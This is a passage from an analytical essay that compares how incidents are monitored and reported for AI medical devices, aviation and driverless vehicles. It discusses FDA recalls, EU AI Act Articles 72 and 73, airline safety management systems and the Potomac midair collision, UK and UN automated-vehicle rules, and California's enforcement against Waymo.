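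Recalls are a second source of evidence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, after a median of 458 days on the market. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one.

The threefold difference is only limited evidence that testing on patients before sale prevents later problems, because devices with and without studies also differ in other ways. When Ren and colleagues took account of these differences, a typical device with no reported safety problem had an estimated 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it lacked a study and 3.7% if it had one, with wide and overlapping intervals. Recall is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a careful company may recall a device for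 a fault that another company would miss.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by 18 European regulators. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching report or notice. The search may have missed some because product names differed. Even so, incident reports probably didn't alert the company in many of these cases, so a regulator that waited for them would have missed many of the problems.

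### The FDA looks for a way to measure

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect changes in it, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the FDA's questions, which covered performance metrics, data sources and what should trigger action.

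In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database for incident reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to move the device reports from MAUDE into it by the end of May. The new database will publish reports faster, but merging databases doesn't supply the missing exposure counts. In August the agency issued a discussion paper that proposes sorting devices that use generative AI by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach on behalf of business. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments.

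The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to finish it in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The most concrete step came in November, when ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals. Yesil describes a plan to analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on dashboards, with ECRI recruiting hospitals until March 2027. The data could show both how many errors occur and how much the devices are used, as a joint replacement registry does for implants. But hospitals that volunteer are probably better than average at noticing errors, so the results may not represent other hospitals.

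ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to switch a device off, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He questioned the value of having a doctor glance at each X-ray after a model has read it, unless the hospital checks how many errors the doctor catches. The delay after Australia's warning about the ASR suggests he is right to worry about who has the authority to act, as well as about measuring errors.

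### The AI Act extends the model

The EU's AI Act applies much of this system to "high-risk" AI outside medicine, including many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 72 requires the developer to write a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. Article 73 requires the developer to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or 10 days if someone has died, or 2 days for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident can be an injury, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Deployers who discover one must inform the developer.

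AI medical devices can also count as high-risk. The Medical Device Regulation already covers injuries, so Article 73 requires separate reports about these devices only for breaches of fundamental rights.

None of this applies in practice yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

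The Act also has no equivalent of Article 88, the most useful part of the medical rules for a statistical system. Suppose the share of good applicants whom a hiring model wrongly rejects rises from 5% to 8%. No one dies as a result, and it may be hard to show that any one rejection broke the law. Article 72 requires the developer to collect data that should reveal the rise, but Article 73 doesn't require the developer to report it. The developer would have to act only if the system no longer met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy.

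### The missed cancer that nobody reports

Every method described so far depends on someone noticing a failure. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. That figure predates hospitals' reporting duties, but AI devices add new reasons for problems to go unreported. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a tool useless may just ignore it, in which case nobody files a report.

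Missed diagnoses are even harder to detect from reports. Suppose a model misses 60 cancers in a year. Twenty of the patients fall ill within that year, five of their doctors look back at the earlier scan, and one of those doctors reports the model. If the model starts missing twice as many cancers, the number of reports rises from one to two, which is too small an increase for any chart to distinguish from chance.

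In this respect, AI devices are the reverse of hip implants. Software can log every decision, so exposure is easy to count, but it is hard to learn which decisions were wrong. A hospital could find out by linking the model's log to a cancer registry and checking which patients cleared by the model were later diagnosed. Breast screening programmes already do something similar when they count cancers that appear between scheduled screens and re-examine the earlier images. This takes years for slow-growing cancers, and the model may have changed by then. But it would eventually find most of the 60 missed cancers, whereas incident reports found one.

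A surveillance system that found every faulty device would still not compensate the patients. A recall removes or repairs the product, and any penalty goes to the government. Americans with an ASR hip received money because they sued, and in 2013 DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle roughly 8,000 claims. Surveillance data can help claimants prove their case, but the reporting rules give them no right to compensation. US law also bars most state-law injury claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding form of review, so a patient may have nobody to sue even when the device's failure is well documented.

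## Aviation: managing safety without blaming the pilot first

Regulators of medical devices learn about many problems only after a device has hurt someone, but airlines have too few crashes to rely on learning that way. No US passenger airline had a major fatal accident between February 2009 and January 2025, so a count of such crashes would have stayed at zero for almost sixteen years. Airlines and regulators therefore also count events that could have ended in a crash, such as two aircraft passing too close together. Recorders capture some of these events, but others stay hidden unless a pilot or air traffic controller admits to a mistake.

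### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system is an organisation's audited routine for finding hazards, measuring safety performance and correcting problems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the international standard in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Countries must require international airlines, air traffic services, certified airports, aircraft manufacturers and some other organisations to have such a system.

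The US rules, published in eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, have the same four parts as ICAO's: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. Suppose an airline plans to fly to an airport in the mountains. Its safety policy already sets measurable goals and defines how staff report hazards and what behaviour leads to discipline. Under risk management, the airline looks for hazards before the flights begin, estimates how likely and severe their effects are, and adopts controls, such as extra simulator training for a steep approach. Safety assurance means collecting data to check whether the controls work. Safety promotion means training staff and explaining the hazards and why procedures have changed.

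The airline must also name an accountable executive, who has the final say over its operations and controls its money and staff. This person signs the safety policy, regularly reviews safety performance and must order action to correct poor performance. Other managers can run the system from day to day, but the executive keeps ultimate responsibility, so it is hard to blame a failure on a safety department that had no budget.

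US airlines already have to follow these rules. Existing charter and air-tour operators and most aircraft manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to comply. Congress called for manufacturers to have safety management systems after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. A company that both designs and builds an aircraft must also send the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a summary of its employees' confidential safety reports every six months.

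### An alert level at work

One common indicator is the number of unstable approaches per 1,000 landings. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up when it reaches a set height above the runway, often 1,000 feet. Software finds these approaches in the aircraft's recorded data, and pilots' reports help explain them.

Suppose an airline makes 10,000 landings a month. Over the past year its monthly rate averaged 30 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings, with a standard deviation of 2. ICAO's safety manual has suggested investigating when a rate is more than three standard deviations above the average for one month, more than two for two consecutive months, or more than one for three consecutive months. For this airline, the alert levels would be 36, 34 and 32 per 1,000 landings.

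| Month | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable approaches per 1,000 landings | 31.2 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

No month comes near 36, but April is the third in a row above 32, so an investigation begins. From February to April the airline had 91 more unstable approaches than usual. Analysts trace 80 of them to one airport, where pilots have reported that controllers now keep aircraft high until late in the approach. The airline warns its crews and, as Part 5 requires, tells the air traffic service about the hazard. The accountable executive reviews the response, and the analysts check whether the rate falls.

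If nothing has changed and the rates follow a normal distribution, a rate will meet one of the three conditions by chance in about 0.6% of months. An airline that tracks 30 indicators would therefore get about two false alarms a year, which is manageable.

A more serious weakness is that these alert levels are based on the airline's own past, so an airline with a steady rate of 60 would hardly ever set off an alarm. Part 5 sets no limit of its own, so a high rate doesn't by itself break the rules. The airline breaks them if it fails to assess its performance or has no process for correcting the problems it finds. The executive is therefore accountable mainly for how the airline responds to its record.

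### The new version of Annex 19

A major revision of Annex 19 became applicable on 26 November 2026. According to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), it drops the requirement that each country set an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation system, because countries had struggled to do so. They must now choose safety indicators instead, and set targets for them where appropriate. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to set a single acceptable error rate for AI, because aviation regulators found an overall level too hard to define even with excellent data and decades of practice.

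Countries must also monitor the safety performance of each airline or other provider and periodically assess its safety management system. ICAO previously only recommended reviewing each provider's performance. This could help with the airline whose rate is always 60, since a regulator can compare it with other airlines. The amendment also extends safety management to certified heliports and to operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally. ICAO expects some of the changes to take two to five years, and a country that doesn't comply can notify ICAO of the difference.

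### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

Pilots' and controllers' reports are valuable because they contain explanations that recorded data can't provide. But a pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude is admitting a violation, and most people won't do that if they could lose their licence for it. Aviation addresses this with an approach called just culture, in which an organisation doesn't punish people for actions that fit their training and experience, but does punish gross negligence, deliberate violations and sabotage.

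Suppose three pilots each take off with the wrong flap setting. The first was interrupted during the checklist and lost her place. The second habitually skips part of the checklist because everyone at his airline does. The third knows the setting is wrong and takes off anyway to avoid a delay. Under a just culture, the airline would look at what interrupted the first pilot, retrain the second and find out why the habit spread, and discipline the third.

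The psychologist James Reason proposed judging unclear cases by whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the pilot leaves the conditions that led to the error in place for the next pilot, as Deming argued about common causes.

Part 5 requires a confidential system through which employees can report problems without fear of reprisal. It also requires a policy on unacceptable behaviour, but each company decides which behaviour is unacceptable. Negligence law sets a different standard, so a pilot who fails to take reasonable care may keep her job under a just culture while her airline still has to compensate an injured passenger.

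In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but word of it had not reached the TWA crew. The FAA then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The FAA also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days.

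Denmark provides some of the best evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001, a new law gave pilots and controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported promptly. Before the law, controllers reported about 15 cases a year in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. In the first year under the law, they reported 40 to 50 such cases and filed 980 reports of all kinds. Flying is unlikely to have suddenly become that much more dangerous. However, the law also made reporting compulsory and allowed punishment for staying silent, so the increase doesn't show how much protection alone achieved.

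### Investigating one crash in depth

Aviation still studies single accidents in more detail than almost any other industry. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, must establish the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States, its chairwoman explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). ICAO's rules make prevention the only purpose of an accident investigation, and US law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Aviation News Online's *ICAO tightens accident investigation rules to boost transparency and independence* reports that revised rules taking effect in November 2028 will reinforce investigators' right to see all relevant evidence without delay.

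On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB adopted its findings in January 2026 and released the final report on 17 February, according to Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026).

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs what each person could see and hear. A controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight, but he was probably looking at another aircraft. The controller then told the crew to pass behind the jet, and the crew missed the instruction because someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone key. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew thought they were below the route's 200-foot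 limit when they were above it.

A near-miss count could not have revealed the altimeter error, but it took data from many flights to show how common the altitude problem was. In the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through that part of the route (49%) exceeded the altitude limit at least once. A disciplinary hearing about one crew would have missed the larger problem, that helicopters could not reliably follow the route. Even a helicopter flying exactly at the limit over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to the runway.

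### The warnings before the Washington collision

Various organisations had been collecting evidence of the danger for years, and the NTSB brought it together after the crash:

| Data | Period | Encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 close calls, among 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 close calls, among 172,518 reports |
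| Radar, within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 |
| Radar, within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | January 2018 – February 2025 | 348 |

The 85 closest encounters in the fourth row occurred during 944,179 airline flights to or from the airport, or about one in 11,000 flights. (The NTSB reports 0.004%, but its own counts give 0.009%.) Many of the encounters in the table broke no rule. Controllers often let pilots keep clear of each other by eye, a practice called visual separation, and the radar data don't show when pilots were using it.

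Reports of close calls with helicopters were easy to overlook, since they made up only about 1 in 190 of the pilots' reports and 1 in 1,900 of the controllers'. Close encounters were much harder to miss in the radar data, but nobody routinely counted them there. PSA Airlines had a safety management system, as the law requires, but no access to the radar-based data. The Army did not ask the FAA for data and had no programme to monitor its own helicopters' flights. The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all of this information and still did not identify the risk.

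One widely used indicator made Washington look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. From 2020 to 2025, these orders occurred 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the collision happened at about 300 feet, and the system gives no orders that close to the ground because they could cause an accident. The indicator therefore left out the altitudes where the danger was greatest.

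The FAA also had software that picked out risky encounters for staff to review. It flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, they looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, not at how close the aircraft had come to colliding. A company that reviews a chatbot's flagged answers only for breaches of its content policy could make the same mistake.

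No alert level would have helped without an agreed measure of close encounters. The FAA had no standard definition of aircraft being too close, and Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that early estimates of the number of encounters conflicted. An alert level based on the past average might not have worked either, because an average month already had 390 encounters within a nautical mile. There was also no limit based on acceptable risk, such as a maximum number of encounters within 500 feet.

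After a near miss in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route. They later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused, partly because its chart rules used that word only for places on the ground. As with the ASR hip implant, the people who noticed the problem lacked the authority to fix it.

The NTSB concluded that the FAA's air traffic organisation had been made aware of the collision risk and had several opportunities to identify it. The probable cause included the placement of the helicopter route, the failure to review it regularly and to act on recommendations, and an overreliance on visual separation. It also included errors by the helicopter crew and the tower team, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter error. The board made 50 new recommendations, including that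 the FAA define a close encounter, publish a database of close encounters and promptly tell everyone involved when one happens. The FAA had run a public database of near midair collisions, but stopped adding to it in 2021 during a change of software.

The investigation also shows the limits of protecting people who report. Army pilots said they felt comfortable raising safety concerns, yet pilots in the brigade involved had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. The NTSB cites research in which pilots gave other reasons for not reporting, including the effort and the belief that nothing would change. Inside the FAA, controllers used their protected reporting system, but some other staff feared retaliation for raising problems. One safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. So people who report need real protection from retaliation, and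 reports have to be easy to file and lead to visible changes.

In December 2025, in a lawsuit over a passenger's death, the government admitted that it had breached its duty of care through mistakes by the helicopter crew and a controller. The victims' families could rely on those single acts when seeking compensation, without proving anything about the 15,214 earlier encounters.

### What AI deployers have and lack

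Safety management works in aviation under conditions that many users of AI don't share. There are few airlines, and regulators can ground them. Pilots and controllers have professional standards and can lose their licences. Competitors also pool their data through an FAA programme that removes identifying details and analyses what remains. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines.

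| Deployer or developer | Few of them? | Regulator that can stop them? | Licensed staff? | Shared data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi companies | Yes | Yes | No driver in the car | Crashes, but not near misses |
| Hospitals using diagnostic models | No | Yes, for the device | Yes | Incident reports, without exposure |
| Banks scoring loan applicants | No | Yes | Mostly not | Defaults, but not wrongful refusals |
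| Employers screening job applicants | No | Rarely | No | Almost none |
| Developers of the largest AI models | Yes | To a limited extent | No | Very little |

Robotaxi companies are the closest match to airlines. Their cars record every hard brake and near miss, much as an airliner records an unstable approach, and new UN rules require makers of automated vehicles to have safety management systems. A regulator could require companies to report these events using common definitions, which would reveal some problems long before anyone dies. Employers who buy a hiring model are the worst match. A small firm can't run an analysis department, so the developer would have to do most of the monitoring for all its customers.

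Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report hazards because they are aboard the aircraft, while a bank's staff lose nothing when a model wrongly refuses a loan. A near miss in the air is easy to recognise from the distance between two aircraft, but it is less clear what counts as one for a diagnostic model. One candidate is a wrong result that a doctor caught in time, which hospitals could count if doctors recorded why they overruled the model.

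Software can log its mistakes without the promise of confidentiality that people may need before reporting theirs, but people still decide whether to examine the log. A company may prefer not to know about a flaw that a claimant could later use against it, and its engineers may fear for their jobs if they report one. Just culture for AI would therefore have to protect developers' employees and the professionals who use the systems.

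Reporting systems for AI are at an early stage. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers began building in 2020 with aviation as one of their models, relies mostly on news stories. It therefore contains mostly harms that journalists noticed and, like the FDA's database of device reports, doesn't record how often the systems were used. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed a common format that would make incident reports from different countries easier to compare.

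A California law that took effect in January 2026 required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. It also protected certain employees who reported serious risks and required the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These parts resemble aviation's rules. But the law's definition of an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so if a model began giving twice as many people wrong medical advice, that might not count as an incident until someone was hurt.

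Outsiders find many flaws in AI systems, and they need protection too. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a central body to pass reports to every affected company. The central body would be especially useful for AI because the same flaw often appears in models from several developers. A similar body could have passed the United crew's warning to other airlines in 1974.

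Protecting safety information makes it harder for injured people to seek compensation. Annex 19 generally bars countries from using protected safety information for anything except safety, with exceptions such as gross negligence and the needs of justice. If AI companies received the same protection for all their data, a patient harmed by an error might be unable to find out that the developer had known about it. A better rule would protect employees' reports and identities but let courts see the model's logs and test results.

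## Rules for driverless vehicles that use both tests

A fleet of driverless cars needs auditing as an airline does, but each car also has to obey traffic law at every junction. An airline's safety management system has no equivalent of a traffic ticket, which police can give a human driver for running a red light even if nobody is hurt and the driver has a spotless record. The newest vehicle rules therefore try to combine a safety standard for the whole fleet with some way of dealing with single acts.

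### International approval without a pass mark

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle standards adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles. It falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer doesn't need separate approval in each country that applies the regulation. Member countries have six months to object (United Nations notice, 2026), and the British government expects the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

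A companion "global technical regulation" comes under a separate 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Sidley, each country would have to put the regulation into effect through its own regulatory process.

Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to run an audited safety management system for as long as the vehicles are in service. The system follows the same basic routine that airlines use. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. For example, a manufacturer might break the claim that its car will stop for pedestrians at night into smaller claims: the sensors detect a person in dark clothes from 60 metres, the software recognises that she is about to cross, and the brakes can stop the car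 in time. It then supplies evidence for each claim from simulations, test tracks and public roads. An assessor might notice that all the road tests took place in dry weather and ask for evidence about rain. According to UN News (2026), the manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible. It could do this by checking simulated stopping distances against real ones.

The regulation requires a driverless system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This makes it harder to design a product for one predictable test, as Volkswagen did. But two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case, and since members recognise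 one another's approvals, a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the more lenient authority.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance. If the reports show that its cars often fail to give way to trams, this contradicts a claim in the safety case, so the authority can act on that specific failure even if the fleet's crash rate is low. Under the 1958 treaty, the authority that approved a vehicle must ensure that the manufacturer corrects any failure to meet the requirements, and UN vehicle regulations normally let it withdraw the approval. Another country that discovers the failure can report it to that authority and may ban the vehicles from its roads until the manufacturer fixes them. In the European Union, national authorities can also order a recall, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

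These powers all concern a type of vehicle. If one car hits a cyclist, national law still determines whether anyone committed an offence and who pays.

### Great Britain's two aims

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling it or watching the road. To guide that decision, the transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles. The principles aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

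A fleet can meet either aim without meeting the other. Suppose people drive 100 million miles and have 100 crashes, while careful and competent drivers would have 0.8 crashes per million miles. Each fleet below replaces 10 million of those miles, and fleet B also drives 5 million miles on trips that people would otherwise have made by train.

| Fleet | Crashes per million miles | Total crashes on the roads | As safe as careful drivers? | Roads safer? |
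|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 99 | No | Yes |
| B | 0.8 | 102 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.8 | 98 | Yes | Yes |

Fleet A would pass a test that required only a positive risk balance. Fleet B adds traffic, but the Act doesn't punish its developer for this. It would be odd to do so, since B's cars drive as well as C's. The second aim shapes the principles, and the minister must publish a report each year on whether authorised vehicles as a group are achieving both aims. If they aren't, the government may have to change the principles or limit traffic in some other way.

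### A company that answers for the driving

Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for it, which the Act calls an authorised self-driving entity. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must make sure the vehicle keeps meeting the standard after it goes on sale. If the car can travel without anyone aboard who is ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. A person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives.

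The Act also defines a traffic infraction by a vehicle. An automated car commits one if it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a human were driving. The government must have arrangements for investigating infractions that could lead to a sanction.

Suppose an automated car runs a red light and nobody is hurt. Investigators get the car's data and find that low sun had blinded its camera, and 5,000 other cars have the same type of camera. The regulator can issue a compliance notice that tells the company to fix the problem, and it can impose a fine. It can also respond to this single infraction by restricting, suspending or withdrawing the authorisation for all these cars. If the infraction caused someone loss or inconvenience, the regulator can issue a redress notice that requires the company to put that right, for example by apologising or paying compensation.

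A company that hides safety information from the regulator commits a crime. Separate inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does in aviation.

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim without anyone having to prove fault or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but the fleet's average safety record doesn't affect the claim.

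Much of this system was not yet in place in 2026. The government was consulting on how to authorise vehicles and regulate them once in use, and no company was operating self-driving vehicles at scale in Britain.

### Judging behaviour or counting collisions

In June 2026 the government published draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). They would hold driverless vehicles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics say that it is a low standard even for people, and unambitious for machines that never get tired. Developers reply that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. The government also worries that a stricter British standard would go beyond the UN rules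 and delay cars that could prevent injuries.

Some people wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a safety level matching that of the safest group of drivers. A numerical standard would be clear, and a company could not meet it by writing a persuasive document. But the government points out that it would have to decide on authorisation before a fleet had driven enough in Britain to show whether it met the standard. It adds that risk varies between types of road, and that problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable.

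The arithmetic supports the government on this point. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or about 5 per billion miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the average driver. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 120 years to drive that far. Collisions that injure someone are about 60 times as common as deaths, but at the human rate this fleet would still have only one or two a year.

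The government therefore bases its ten draft principles mainly on behaviour. For example, a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and respond safely to the emergency services. Two of the principles also concern the vehicles' overall record. Under one, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, so a lower average risk would not justify such an increase for cyclists. Under the other, any comparison with human drivers should be with sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in similar places.

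Research on public opinion helped to persuade the government. In six workshops across three locations, participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and they tended to describe good driving by what a driver does rather than by statistics or outcomes. One suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. A survey by DG Cities found that setting the standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support. These findings show how people talk about driving, which matters if they are to trust the rules, but they don't show that behaviour predicts injuries.

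In *Automated vehicles*, the government assumes that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, such vehicles will together be as safe as those drivers and the roads will become safer. This reasoning has a gap because it depends on the list of behaviours being complete. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch authority is considering a comparison with drivers good enough to train as examiners. But an examiner's checklist covers the mistakes that people make, so a machine could pass and still mistake a white lorry for the sky, an error that a human learner who has passed can be trusted not to make.

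Testing behaviour also involves statistics. A car that fails to give way at one pedestrian crossing in 500 has an 82% chance of getting through a test of 100 crossings without a mistake. Showing with 95% confidence that a car's failure rate is below one in 500 would take about 1,500 crossings without a mistake. Developers can run that many in simulation, so the UN rules on credible simulations are very important.

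The argument against a numerical standard is strong for the decision to authorise a vehicle but weaker for the annual report, because data from real mileage will eventually be available. The government could say which injury rates it will use, and which drivers it will compare the vehicles with, before it knows whether the results are favourable.

### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

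No federal authority approves a driverless car before it goes on American roads. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the existing standards, and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, watches for problems afterwards. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles in about a year, according to the California State Assembly's briefing for a June 2026 hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can require a recall.

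In July 2026, a month after the UN vote, NHTSA asked for comments on updating its voluntary guidance, including a possible chapter on safety management systems. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the comment period runs until July 2027. The federal government is therefore unlikely to require such systems soon.

NHTSA also examines single crashes. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution. It listed circumstances a careful driver would have noticed: school drop-off time, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. This is close to Koopman and Widen's reasonable-driver test, although the regulator is looking for a defect rather than seeking compensation for the child.

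### California's notices of noncompliance

States set traffic law, and police in California long had no good way to enforce it against a car without a driver. A law passed in 2024, and rules that followed in April 2026, let an officer issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer. An officer who sees a driverless car make an illegal turn can leave the notice with the car's registration papers. The manufacturer must send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car put people in danger. The DMV can then ask for video and data on the car's speed, steering and braking.

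The notice carries no fine of its own, so a single one affects a company much less than a ticket affects a person, but notices are useful as evidence. The April rules also require companies to report their total mileage, which should let the DMV calculate violations per mile. That rate will greatly understate bad driving, because police see very few violations. But a cluster of notices about one manoeuvre could still reveal a flaw.

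Companies must also report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, including how long it stayed there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV had previously learned of these incidents from social media and the news. Another rule requires reports of hard braking on faster roads, which is roughly equivalent to a near miss in aviation. This rule applies only to vehicles with a testing permit, so Waymo's commercial service is exempt.

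Before April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, the department persuaded the company to halve its fleet rather than take such a drastic step. The DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs, as well as the hours, areas, types of road and weather in which they drive.

The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that similar incidents had happened in May. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June over the same kind of problem, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of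 driving in construction zones* (2026). NHTSA had counted 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026).

Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo said that the freeway construction incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Its cars could continue on ordinary streets, where its record is good. The freeway ban seems better than a $300 ticket or a statewide shutdown because it removes the cars only from the roads where they kept making the mistake.

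### Driving past school buses

In Texas, as in other states, drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars began breaking this rule after a software update that was not specific to school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the update was dated 20 August 2025, reached most cars in mid-September, and changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses. After the update, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its stop arm was still out.

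NHTSA opened an investigation in October based on a single media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before. Because the cars shared their software, one violation was a good reason to suspect the whole fleet.

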